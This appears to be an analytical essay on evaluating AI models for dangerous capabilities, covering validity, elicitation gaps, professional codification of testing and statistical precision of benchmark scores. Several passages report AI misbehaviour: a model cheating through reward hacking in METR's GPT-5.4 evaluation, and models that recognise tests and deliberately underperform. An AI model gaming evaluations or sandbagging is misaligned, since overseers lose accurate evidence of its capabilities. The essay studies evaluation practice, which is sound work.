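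As a partial remedy, Collins proposed that scientists report how hard a measurement had been. They might write that their first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that later ones took about seven runs each. An evaluation report could likewise state how many setups the team tried and how much the best score rose in the final week. If the score doubled on the last day, readers would know not to treat it as the model's limit.

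Comparing people trained only on manuals with apprentices from an experienced team would test the tacit-skill objection directly. If both groups elicited about as much capability from an unfamiliar model, the objection would be hard to defend. If the apprentices elicited much more, and the manual-trained group caught up after a few weeks of working with the experienced team, advocates of standardisation would have to accept that their manuals leave out something important.

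### Three ways to misread a good score

The measurement objection would still apply even if anyone could learn to run the tests perfectly. It concerns three kinds of validity, and material from UK AISI can illustrate each.

Construct validity is at risk whenever evaluators use a proxy. For example, they can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they may ask them to grow a harmless virus instead. The institute says evaluators then need evidence and expert help to show that the proxy is appropriate. If the hardest step in producing a dangerous virus isn't part of growing the harmless one, the test measures ordinary laboratory skill.

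A test has ecological validity if its conditions are similar enough to real use for the result to apply there. An automated test typically consists of complete, well-worded questions. A novice might ask a vague question, misunderstand the answer and never notice a mistake. The institute acknowledges that its automated tests don't mirror real use, and suggests taking some prompts from recorded conversations between inexperienced users and AI systems.

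Inference validity is whether the evaluator's conclusion follows from the result. The institute found that performance could vary greatly between areas of cybersecurity. A model might be poor at breaking encryption but good at finding flaws in websites. Its low score on an encryption test would be accurate, but an evaluator who concluded that the model couldn't help hackers would be wrong.

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argued in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that AI evaluation in general had neglected how systems perform in real use. They considered fixed benchmarks a poor guide to this, and thought red-teaming and one-off audits were not systematic enough to replace them. They cited a finding that by December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with the systems. The group included researchers from Google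 DeepMind, Microsoft, Anthropic and several universities.

They wanted evaluators to learn from older fields, which had revised their measurements as their understanding of the harm improved. The car industry at first concentrated on drivers' mistakes, which led to driving lessons, licences and laws against drunk driving. A permanent standard written then would have covered only drivers. As accidents continued to increase, attention moved to how well the car withstood a crash. In Europe, the idea of a safe car later expanded to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists.

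Weidinger and colleagues called for shared tools and better-funded institutions, and mentioned Inspect as an early effort of this kind, so they were not arguing against codification. But their argument implies that a standard can come too soon, before anyone has compared the measure with real outcomes. José Orallo, who studies AI evaluation at Cambridge, told Transformer for *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* that AI evaluation was "in disarray", mostly because some people were ignoring the lessons of the past. If he is right, other fields have already written down some of what evaluators need.

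The comparison with cars is limited, because car makers could learn from a great many crashes. Similarly, reports to a US database helped reveal that Covid vaccines could cause heart inflammation, especially in teenage boys. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks to check test scores against. Checking scores against real incidents may work better for cyberattacks, which are much more frequent.

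### Danger outside the model

Weidinger and colleagues used the example of misinformation to explain why testing a model alone is not enough. Evaluators can check a model's answer for accuracy by reading it. But they have to study people to find out whether they would believe a false answer, and the systems through which people share it to find out how far it would spread.

An expert can find errors in a model's instructions for a biological attack, but only a study with novices can show whether novices could follow them. Whether a novice could get the materials depends partly on how strictly DNA suppliers screen their orders. If suppliers tightened their screening, the model would become less dangerous, but its evaluation score would stay the same.

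Standardisers can reply that threat models and uplift studies already cover much of this. They can also argue that a simple test needn't be realistic if it predicts the result of a realistic one, as when doctors use a blood test to decide who needs a biopsy. UK AISI planned to start its early testing with automated tests, which took one to two weeks including the report. Worrying results would lead to more intensive work, up to full expert red-teaming and uplift studies, which could take several weeks. The institute said it was still an open question how far the automated tests could stand in for the more intensive ones.

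Researchers could test whether automated scores predict the results of uplift studies by running both on the same models. If the scores were predictive, including for new models, the measurement objection would be much weaker. The worst finding for the standardisers would be a model that did poorly on the automated tests but gave novices substantial help. Under a tiered system, the low scores might have led evaluators to skip the uplift study that revealed the problem.

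### Why absence is harder to show than presence

An evaluator can show that a model has a capability by getting it to do the task once, as long as the model didn't cheat or already have the answer. A failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the evaluator may have used the wrong prompt, poor tools or too few attempts.

Apollo Research gave an example from late 2023. Google used a new prompting method to get a record score from its Gemini Ultra model on a popular test of general knowledge, beating OpenAI's GPT-4. Days later, Microsoft used another method to get a slightly higher score from GPT-4. The improvement came from the prompting, so GPT-4's earlier score had understated what it could do.

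How much a failure to find a dangerous ability should reassure anyone depends on how good the evaluators are at finding it. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model has the ability, and that if it does, they will find it with probability *q*. Suppose also that they never detect an ability that isn't there, so a positive result is conclusive. If they find nothing, the chance that the model has the ability is (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*). This is about 9% for a team that would find the ability nine times out of ten, and 33% for a team that would find it half the time.

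Evaluators don't know *q*, because a team that misses an ability may get no sign that it has missed anything. Collins's laser builders were in a better position because they could see that their laser wasn't working, and they knew from the Canadians that a working one was possible.

Repeating the test gives only limited reassurance. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%. But at a 3% success rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The evaluator's calculation also covers only the prompts and tools used in the test, and an attacker might have better ones.

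Errors in the sapphire measurements were similarly lopsided. A crystal could lose energy in many ways, such as friction with the thread, and each would make the reading too low, while very little could accidentally make it too high. Physicists therefore had a reason to take Moscow's high figures seriously even when nobody else could match them. AI evaluations have more sources of falsely high scores, such as the reward hacking METR discounted when it evaluated GPT-5.4. Still, when two competent teams disagree and both have checked for cheating, the higher score is usually the better guide to what the model can do.

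A model that recognises a test might also underperform on purpose. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) advises evaluators to assume that this recognition affects any test in which they can't look inside the model.

The standardisers' best answer is that engineers rarely prove a negative either. Aircraft designers show that a wing can withstand one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service, not that it can never break. METR used similar logic in 2023 when it chose tasks easier than surviving autonomously in the real world. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should also allow a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

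A margin works only if the people setting it know how large it has to be. Aircraft designers know a lot about how the strength of their materials varies, and evaluators would need similar knowledge about the size of the elicitation gap. If months of further work by outside teams usually raised models' scores by a small, predictable amount, evaluators could add a margin and treat a low score as good evidence that a capability was absent. If the increases were large and erratic, evaluators could rule out dangerous capabilities only in models that were nowhere near having them.

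## The case that codified testing will pass out of specialists' hands

Sociologists who study the professions argue that once an occupation has turned part of its skill into procedures, cheaper staff, a rival occupation or a machine can often take that part over. Evaluators could therefore lose work by writing good testing manuals. This gives reason to doubt that experienced evaluators will keep doing the testing, as both supporters and critics of written methods tend to assume.

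### How occupations lose work

In *The System of Professions* (1988), the sociologist Andrew Abbott divided professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. A doctor diagnoses a patient by gathering information and matching it to a known disease, and treats the patient by prescribing a drug, for example. Inference is the reasoning from diagnosis to treatment. The doctor needs little of it to treat a simple ear infection, but a lot when a patient's kidney disease rules out the usual drug.

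Inference is the hardest part to hand over. If a diagnosis leads directly to a treatment, someone with a lookup table can do the job. Abbott thought a profession could also rely too much on inference, because members who treat every case as unique can't easily show outsiders that their methods work.

In Abbott's account, abstract knowledge protects a profession's jurisdiction because it lets members explain why a routine works, handle cases the routine doesn't cover, and claim new problems. His *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship* (1998) gives the example of psychiatrists, who started in mental hospitals and in the early twentieth century took over outpatients whom neurologists had been treating. The clergy, by contrast, helped create social work, and the social workers then rejected them as amateurs.

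*The system of professions*, a review of Abbott's 1988 book of the same name, recounts how librarians lost cataloguing work to clerical staff as it went from an esoteric skill to a codified one. The work stayed in the library but no longer did much to support the librarians' claim to special expertise.

Haroun Jamous and Bernard Peloille expressed a similar idea as a ratio in *Professions or Self-Perpetuating Systems?* (1970), a study of French university hospitals. They divided work into technicality, which people can master and pass on as rules, and indetermination, which escapes rules and which practitioners put down to experience, talent or some other personal quality. Professions have a high ratio of indetermination to technicality. Nobody has a good way to calculate this ratio for a real occupation, but members of a profession have a motive to keep it high, and they can do so by declining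 to write things down. Evaluators who call their work an art may therefore be right and also be protecting their position.

Harold Wilensky argued in *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964) that a profession's knowledge should be neither too vague nor too precise. If it is too vague, everyone thinks they understand it, and if it is too precise, most people can learn it as a set of rules. Evaluation has parts at both extremes. Any politician or company lawyer can have an opinion on whether a model gives novices "meaningful" assistance, and a competent programmer can use ARENA's free exercises to learn how to run a question set.

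### The exposed parts of an evaluation

In Abbott's terms, running a dangerous-capability test resembles diagnosis, judging what the score implies is inference, and mitigation, such as filtering a model's answers or restricting who can use it, is treatment. Codification mainly opens the running of tests to non-specialists, but it opens some of the inference too. Once somebody has chosen the tests and the models to compare, an office assistant could make a comparison like the one in the Code World Model report. A law that set a numerical threshold would make much more of the inference routine. A question like the one METR and Anthropic disagreed on about automated AI research is less open to non-specialists, because access to Anthropic's private evidence did not settle it.

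Running a test is also hard to separate from interpreting it. METR corrected its first estimate for GPT-5.4 only because reviewers noticed the model's cheating. A contractor who just followed the instructions might have reported the uncorrected score. *Complexity, Routines, and Reflexivity in Professional Work*, a journal editorial, describes a similar problem in medicine. Even after a precise diagnosis, patients may need different treatments because of allergies or other illnesses, so doctors have to stay alert and adjust. The more often evaluators meet such surprises, the longer specialists will have to stay involved in testing.

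Evaluators are in a weaker position than doctors, who prescribe treatment as well as interpret tests. The developer usually decides what to do about a dangerous model. If other people took over running the tests, evaluators would be left only with interpreting the results, and developers and governments also have claims to that role.

Abbott points out that expertise can reside not only in people but also in things, such as legal forms and calculating machines, and in organisations, such as hospitals and large accounting firms. He thought things had mostly taken over the dullest work and had seldom threatened a profession. Libraries, for example, used microfilm to extend their collections, though people had expected it to replace librarians. He considered organisations a greater threat to professions, because they can take on work at every level of difficulty and outsiders often own them.

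On this view, evaluators should worry less about Inspect than about the companies that own the models and the computers. But Abbott worried less about tools partly because they could not change themselves and because there was no automatic way to summarise qualitative information. Language models can now summarise it, so his reassurance is weaker for evaluators than it was for librarians in 1998.

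His theory also explains the past better than it predicts the future. The review of his book concludes that the theory can show where occupations are likely to fight over work, but not which will win.

### Distrust as a source of rules

Abbott explains how an occupation can lose codified work, which makes it puzzling that occupations codify their work at all. The historian Theodore Porter offers an answer in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He describes quantification as a way of using rules to restrain personal judgement, and thinks that scientists came to idealise it partly in response to modern politics and administration. In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin, Porter says that these methods developed inside various institutions and never simply by imitating science. Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024) draws out the implication that some fields adopted explicit procedures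 because outsiders didn't trust their members, not because the procedures gave better results.

Some occupations resisted. When a British parliamentary committee looked in 1853 for rules that would separate sound life insurers from unsound ones, actuaries told it that the job needed skilled judgement. Rob Hagendijk, reviewing Porter's book, contrasts their success with that of American accountants, who failed to resist similar pressure in the twentieth century. French civil engineers also kept their discretion, which Porter attributes to their being an elite closely tied to a centralised state. The US Army Corps of Engineers had less protection. Railways, power companies and rival agencies disputed its plans for dams and flood defences, and it relied increasingly on formal comparisons of costs and benefits.

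AI developers have a commercial interest in the results of their own tests, so outsiders have good reason to distrust what they report. If Porter is right, developers will face pressure to adopt fixed scores and thresholds, whether or not these measure danger better than experts do. Government evaluators may find it easier to resist this pressure, as the French engineers did.

Anthropic moved away from fixed thresholds and toward risk reports, which is some evidence against a simple version of Porter's argument that distrust produces rules. A defender could reply that distrust does this only when the people who feel it have enough power to demand rules.

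Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can become a ritual once its rules are established. Organisations learn to produce records that auditors can check, the auditors check the records instead of the work, and everyone is reassured by the result. Similarly, an AI developer could publish a complete STREAM report with every model, and an outside assessor could tick every item, without either asking whether the test predicts what a novice could do.

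In The Independent in 1994, Power accepted that businesses and public bodies tend towards fraud and waste without strict outside checks. He objected that Britain had let a narrow kind of audit displace other forms of accountability, including face-to-face ones. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) still held that auditing can add value to the work it checks.

### Laboratory tests

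About a century ago, clinical laboratories had to decide who should run routine tests. American pathologists, who are doctors, set up a registry in 1928 to certify laboratory technicians. Its early code of ethics required technicians to work under a doctor's supervision and forbade them to offer their own diagnoses. Machines took over much of the bench work after the AutoAnalyzer, which ran blood chemistry tests automatically, went on sale in 1957.

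Doctors kept their authority even when technologists ran the tests. In *The Mason Clinic*, the US National Labor Relations Board considered whether a clinic's medical technologists counted as professionals. It found that they mainly ran tests that doctors requested to help diagnose and treat patients. Each technologist was responsible for operating the equipment properly and performing the test accurately.

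Pregnancy testing moved further out of specialists' hands. In the 1940s a laboratory might inject a woman's urine into a frog and see whether the frog laid eggs. Now a woman can buy a test and read the result herself. Doctors kept the authority to interpret tests mainly where they had to combine the result with other facts about the patient.

Cervical smears are a more worrying precedent, because technicians came to decide which results an expert would see. In the United States, a technician examines each slide, passes anything abnormal to a pathologist, and can report a normal slide without consulting one. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories were paying technicians by the slide, rushing them, and missing cancers. Congress passed a law the next year, and the rules under it limit each technician to 100 slides a day and require laboratories to recheck at least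 10% of the cases reported as normal.

Suppose the laboratory picks the 10% at random and the second look never misses anything. If a technician has wrongly passed 20 slides, the check has about an 88% chance of catching at least one of them, which could expose the poor work. But if the technician missed a particular woman's cancer, the check has only a 10% chance of finding it.

AI evaluation could end up with a similar arrangement if routine staff run the first tests and experts see only the worrying results, as in UK AISI's early plan for tiered testing. Random checks would then be a good way to find careless contractors, but they would probably miss the one model whose dangerous ability a careful contractor had overlooked.

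Specialists who kept authority over the results could still lose the business. *How healthcare professionals transition from being self-employed to being employees* examines French medical biologists, the specialists who run France's medical testing laboratories, using 40 interviews, 18 hours of observation and 314 archival records. It describes their case as part of a wider change in which large companies entered healthcare and many self-employed professionals became employees, often reluctantly.

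### Company audits

Auditing firms give much of the routine work to their own junior staff, who check samples of invoices and confirm bank balances. A partner then decides whether the accounts give a fair picture and signs the opinion. Arthur Andersen, one of the largest firms when Abbott was writing, had also taken over some of the training. It hired people straight from undergraduate courses and trained them on a campus it had bought from a defunct college.

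Attempts to reduce the audit partner's judgement to arithmetic did not replace it. Auditors often treated an error of less than 5% of profit as too small to matter. In 1999 the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned against relying on that figure alone, because a smaller error could still make a loss look like a profit. Here the SEC, a distrustful outsider, wanted more judgement, which one would not expect from Porter's argument.

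American auditors still interpret accounts, but they have lost much of their authority over the rules. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The year after Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to write auditing standards for listed companies and inspect their auditors, work that the profession had largely done for itself.

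Muzio, who studies professional misconduct, attributes scandals such as Enron to badly managed boundaries in and around the professions. Boundaries that are too weak, too strong or too uncertain can lead to problems such as capture and conflicts of interest. Qualified experts had reviewed Enron's accounts, but they depended on the company for their fees, so leaving interpretation to them did not protect investors.

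In both precedents, people with less training took over routine work while someone more senior kept the harder interpretation. AI evaluators may not be the ones who keep it. In medicine, much of the authority to interpret results belongs to the treating doctor, whose nearest equivalent in AI is the developer. Evaluators could end up in the technologists' position, producing an accurate number at someone else's request. Scale AI accepted a similar role when it left the analysis of its DualChem results to the government.

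### Why losing the routine work could be a gain

Wilensky was describing what an occupation needs to keep a monopoly, and the public has no particular reason to want evaluators to have one. AISI seems to agree, since it gives its tools away. If ordinary engineers could run most of the tests reliably, they could properly evaluate many more models, including updates and open models that the best-known teams don't have time to test.

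Suppose an evaluation takes a specialist ten days, six spent following procedures and four using judgement. If technicians took over five of the procedural days, the specialist could contribute to two evaluations in the same ten days. The specialist's ratio of judgement to procedure, in Jamous and Peloille's terms, would rise from 4:6 to 4:1. Losing routine work can therefore make a job more professional, although fewer people may have it.

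Abbott similarly predicted a growing distance in libraries between a small core of professionals, who would maintain the databases and indexing systems, and a larger group, who would help people use them. He noted that accounting and statistics were already organised this way. In AI evaluation, the core might write threat models and design new tests, while a much larger group ran the tests for developers, regulators and customers.

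Having more testers could also make testing more independent. A developer that wants an outside evaluation can now choose from only a few experienced organisations, which rely on developers for access. If many teams could do the work to the same standard, a regulator could assign one to each developer and have another repeat part of the test.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested an arrangement of this sort with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other teams recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

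That experiment depended on codified methods, which let a second team measure the same chimney in the same way. The researchers could therefore swap auditors and check their readings. But auditors in the comparison group also had standard methods, and many still reported false readings. Codified tests would make AI evaluators easier to replace, but whether the evaluators became more independent would depend on who chose and paid them.

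The distrust that Porter describes may also be justified. Rules that limit an expert's judgement also limit favouritism and wishful thinking, and a developer with a product ready to launch has plenty of reason for both. Outsiders might reasonably prefer a somewhat cruder test they can check to a better one they have to take on trust.

Specialists may have more useful things to do anyway. Abbott says that engineers typically spend their first ten to fifteen years doing hands-on technical work, about as long as what they learned in their education stays useful, before moving into management or retraining. Knowledge of how to test AI models probably stays useful for much less time. An expert who spends a month running a saturated benchmark has a month less to work out how to measure AI research ability. The psychiatrists who left the mental hospitals benefited from the move, but they had other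 work to go to.

Abbott recommended that librarians accept being a "federated profession", a loose grouping of people who do different work and hold different qualifications. Its members give up their monopoly, some of their autonomy and perhaps some status. In return, they can absorb new specialities and move when the work changes. Evaluation already looks like this, so evaluators may have less to lose from codification than doctors or lawyers would.

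Handing off routine tests may eventually make it harder to train new specialists. Abbott thought that some expertise would always have to remain in people, because only professionals can train new ones. Junior auditors learn by doing routine checks in the same firm as the partners who will judge the results. If a separate company ran all the routine AI tests, young specialists might never read enough transcripts to learn when a score looks wrong. Evaluation teams could require every new specialist to run routine tests for a year, much as trainee pathologists spend time in the laboratory, but they would have to keep enough of that work in-house.

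## How much of an evaluation the written guidance covers

How much of an evaluation a newcomer could take over depends partly on how much of it is written down. The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is a good place to check because it takes new third-party evaluators through an evaluation step by step. It covers automated evaluations, in which a program or an LLM judge marks the answers, and is written for evaluators using tests that somebody else has built.

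Suppose a small testing firm follows this guidance. A government department wants to know whether a new model is good enough at diagnosing failed laboratory experiments to get a novice past a difficult step. The firm has found 200 questions about harmless experiments. The department will ask for stronger safeguards if the model can answer more than half of questions of this kind.

### From the objective to the test run

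The Network tells the firm to start by writing down why it is doing the evaluation, then to define exactly what it is measuring, what it is leaving out, and any separate skills involved. For example, written questions can test the skill of diagnosing a failure from a description, but not the separate skill of noticing at the bench that something has gone wrong.

The guidance helps less with deciding whether troubleshooting is the right thing to worry about. The Network's members agreed early on that every evaluation needs a clear objective. But UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, still listed as an open question whether evaluations should use "risk models" (much the same as threat models). According to AISI's summary, the French institute has since suggested setting priorities by working out what decision the evaluation will inform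 and which results would change it. The firm has done this, since a score above 50% would lead it to strengthen its safeguards.

Next the firm has to show that its questions suit the objective. The Network recommends surveying public benchmarks, watching for saturation, and then checking each candidate benchmark. The firm should read some of the questions, find out how their writers validated them, and consider whether the answers could have been in the model's training data. It should also record whether the questions measure the ability directly, are conceptually related to it, or predict a later outcome.

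These questions are only conceptually related to the dangerous experiments that worry the department. The firm has to support the connection with threat models and expert advice, but the guidance doesn't say how much support is enough. If a virologist thought that dangerous experiments fail in different ways from harmless ones, that objection could invalidate the evaluation, but a firm that didn't know any virologists might never hear it.

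The instructions are more definite about how the firm should design its procedure. It has to mark every model's answers by the same criteria, but it doesn't have to give them all the same prompt. To get the best performance, the firm should adapt the prompt to the model it is testing, using questions that won't count towards the final score.

Many of the other instructions tell the firm to record a choice but not which one to make. The firm should document and justify how much randomness it allows in the answers, how much reasoning the model does, and whether the model's safeguards are on. Safeguards alone could determine the result, since a model that refuses half the questions can't score above 50%. The Network allows either setting if the firm gives a reason. It also acknowledges that nobody has a robust way to prevent unintended refusals, so the firm has to look for them in the logs.

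The guidance is most complete on the engineering. The firm numbers each version of the test and records the exact code, model version and settings. It keeps full logs and labels every run, so nobody later mistakes a trial run for the real one. It starts with small runs and moves to the full test once they work. A competent programmer could do all of this without knowing any biology.

Debugging takes more experience. The Network lists common problems, such as a model finding the answers online or recognising that it is being tested, and advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failed or odd runs. The list will help a beginner more with known problems than with new ones.

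The company hosting a model may have configured it badly, which can make the model look weaker than it is. The Network therefore suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores, or with other published evaluations, and investigating large discrepancies. This is sensible, but it can make the developer's figures the reference for an independent test, and a firm that looks for mistakes only when its results differ from those figures will tend to end up agreeing with them.

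### Where the guidance stops

The firm now has a score, and the guidance ends, because the Network left the interpretation of results out of its scope. It excluded eight things in all, and named further reading for only three of them when it set out the scope:

- Interpreting results: the Network names no document, but others partly fill the gap. The last stage of NIST AI 800-2 covers statistical analysis and how to word a claim, and a companion post from Canada covers uncertainty, saturation and conflicts of interest.
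- Building new tests: it names nothing in the scope section, though a later footnote refers readers to UK AISI's work on marking schemes for long answers.
- Agent tasks: it recommends NIST AI 800-2, METR's *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations*, the Princeton researchers' study of agent reliability, and a guide to building agent benchmarks by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025).
- Uplift studies: it recommends RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025). NIST's November draft now covers these studies too.
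- Open-world evaluations, which give models long and messy real-world tasks: it recommends a 2026 paper by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues.
- Expert assessment of whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level: it names nothing.
- Safeguard testing: it names nothing.
- Propensity testing: it names nothing.

Among tests for dangerous capabilities, this guidance clearly covers only question sets. The Network had a sensible reason to start there, since it expects automated tests to be among the first that new evaluators run. It may cover the other areas later, and AISI says agents will get particular attention in the next round. For now, someone who learned only from this document could run the early screening tests but not the more intensive ones that follow a worrying result.

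More documents would probably fill some of these gaps better than others. Agent testing already has several guides, and much of the difficulty is in software that people can share. An expert assessment relies on specialists' judgement, so the firm could use a guide to recruit specialists and record their opinions, but not to replace them.

In the Canadian post, ISED wants almost every evaluation to include a confidence interval, which gives the firm a way to describe the uncertainty in its score. The department can't use that interval to determine how good at troubleshooting a model has to be before it is dangerous.

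### Fifty questions and a threshold

A firm can follow the instructions correctly and still be unable to answer its client's question. Evaluators who keep adjusting a prompt until the score rises are partly fitting it to the quirks of particular questions, so if they report the score on those same questions, they will probably overstate what the model can do. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To avoid it, evaluators should divide the questions into three separate groups: two to five for getting to know the model, 70–80% for tuning the prompt and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final test, which they don't look at until then.

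The firm sets aside 4 of its 200 questions for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final test. After tuning, the model answers 30 of the 50 test questions correctly, a score of 60%.

For a score *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here it is 14 percentage points, so the model's success rate on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The department's threshold of 50% is inside that range. With the same score on all 200 questions, the margin would be about 7 points and the range 53% to 67%, entirely above the threshold, but the firm has already used up 150 of those questions.

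Any result from 19 to 31 correct answers would have left the threshold inside the range. For those results, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. A score of 60% leads to stronger safeguards if the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, but not if the department has to show that it is above. The firm can't settle who has that burden by running the test more carefully, and the guidance doesn't cover it.

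A statistician could have predicted this problem with a power analysis, which the Network recommends where possible. A power analysis calculates in advance how many questions the evaluator needs to detect a difference of a given size. If the model's true success rate is 60%, the firm has about a one-in-three chance of getting a score on 50 questions that puts the whole range above 50%. For a four-in-five chance, it would need nearly 200 held-back questions, or almost 800 questions in total if it holds back a quarter.

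The firm could also have divided its questions differently. In a footnote, the Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory and tuning sets is usually what matters. If the firm had tuned on 96 questions and held back 100, a score of 60% would have had a margin of just under 10 points, and the range would barely have cleared the threshold. But with fewer tuning questions, the firm might have found a worse prompt and got a lower score. People learn how many questions they need for tuning mainly by tuning many prompts, so an experienced team would probably divide the questions better than a beginner.

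### Why asking again doesn't help much

The firm might try to make its result more precise by asking each of the 50 questions several times. The earlier variance formula implies that this would help only a little, because the test would still contain only 50 questions.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things that a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions similar to those. With enough repetition, the firm could find the model's benchmark accuracy on its 50 questions almost exactly. But the department wants to know how well the model would do on the next problem a novice brings to it, which is a matter of generalized accuracy. For that purpose, the firm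 still has a sample of only 50 questions, however many times it repeats them.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five about 80% of the time, so extra runs seldom revealed anything new. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model whose answers varied most.

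Unlimited repetition would cut the firm's margin from 14 points to about 12 if its model behaved like the median one, and to slightly over 10 if it behaved like the most variable one. The threshold would stay inside the range in both cases.

Repetition can also make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose the firm asks each question five times and treats the 250 answers as independent. The formula then gives a margin of 6 points, and the model appears clearly above the threshold. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals calculated this way were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems. When they calculated the intervals properly, they couldn't tell the two models apart in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

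Repeating a test may be more useful for agents, whose results seem to vary more. In a joint exercise by the Network's members, two models each attempted 79 hacking puzzles ten times. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that one model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on 49% of the puzzles, and the other did so on 57%. Uncertainty in the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

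Statistical modelling can extract a little more information from the same questions. Keller and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from 22 models' results on three benchmarks, which let them calculate narrower intervals for generalized accuracy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the method relies on more assumptions than a simple average but gives evaluators some ways to check them. It can also identify questions that may be faulty. The firm would benefit less, because results from only one model give it little evidence of how hard each question is.

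These margins also leave out errors that more questions can't remove. An LLM judge may favour a particular model's style, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that adding judges reduces this error while adding questions does not. The prompt and the test environment can also shift a score, and the Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* quotes NIST's warning that the statistical analysis may not account for either. Evaluators need to compare teams that made different choices to find out how large these effects are.

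### Whether different teams get the same score

In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tried to get matching results on an easy task, testing one open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on public benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. All three teams gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, but their scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

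The teams shared their code and logs and went through the transcripts together. They found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. Better instructions could have prevented most of the original gap, so this case supports the argument for standards. It also shows how much can go wrong on a simple test with a known answer key, and Singapore's team had no obvious reason to doubt its 89.9% until it saw the other scores.

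The teams' scores differed for a different reason on SQuAD2.0, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage doesn't contain the answer. Here the teams deliberately used different prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and scored 77.5. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning, spent longer improving its instructions, and scored 82.7.

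The British and American teams reported uncertainties of 0.4 and 0.3 points, but their scores were 9.4 points apart. Each score was accurate for the prompt that team used. Someone who read only one report would have thought the model's ability was known far more precisely than it was.

Teams may also agree on what a model did but disagree on whether it passed. In the part of the Network's third exercise, on agents, that dealt with fraud and leaks of personal information, evaluators had to consider an agent that sends somebody's personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some people would call that a leak and others ordinary medical care. Seah and colleagues recommend agreeing on such cases before the test, but that only helps with cases somebody has anticipated.

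Even a single team may get different results when it repeats an evaluation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of a 95-task test of how well models use software tools. The settings were identical, but the scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. Some of the variation arose because the model did the tasks differently each time. The software also generated new marking criteria for every run, so similar work could pass in one run and fail in the next. Evaluators could remove this second source of variation by fixing the criteria in advance.

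The Singaporean and Korean institutes did fix them in advance. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested whether agents doing office work would reveal confidential information, such as a password in a welcome email to a new employee. The study is useful because the two teams worked separately from a common plan, although leaking data isn't a dangerous capability. They shared 12 scenarios, three models, the marking criteria and an LLM judge. Each team then built its own software and office tools, and ran every model ten times on every scenario.

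The table gives the number of runs, out of 60, in which the agent did everything correctly and handled all the data safely. Singapore's percentages exclude 17 runs that reached its step limit, but the table counts those runs as unsuccessful.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's runs | Korea's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Singapore | A | 10 | 9 |
| Designed by Singapore | B | 35 | 21 |
| Designed by Singapore | C | 14 | 16 |
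| Designed by Korea | A | 12 | 12 |
| Designed by Korea | B | 20 | 19 |
| Designed by Korea | C | 10 | 11 |

In five of the six rows, the teams are within two runs of each other, even though they built their software separately. In the other row, Model B succeeded in 58% of Singapore's runs and 35% of Korea's, a gap unlikely to be due to chance alone. Both teams found that the model almost never mishandled the data in those scenarios, but they disagreed about how often it completed the work, and that measurement is the part of the study most like a capability test.

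Despite the similar totals, the teams' results also differ on which model was best. On the criteria for correct work in Korea's scenarios, Model A came last in Singapore's runs and first in Korea's. Some of the difference between the teams comes from which runs were counted. Model C met 89.7% of these criteria in Singapore's runs and 74.2% in Korea's, but Singapore's figure leaves out eight runs that reached the step limit. Counting those runs as meeting none of their criteria would lower the figure to 79%. The same adjustment would lift Model A above Model C in Singapore's ranking, but Model B would still come first.

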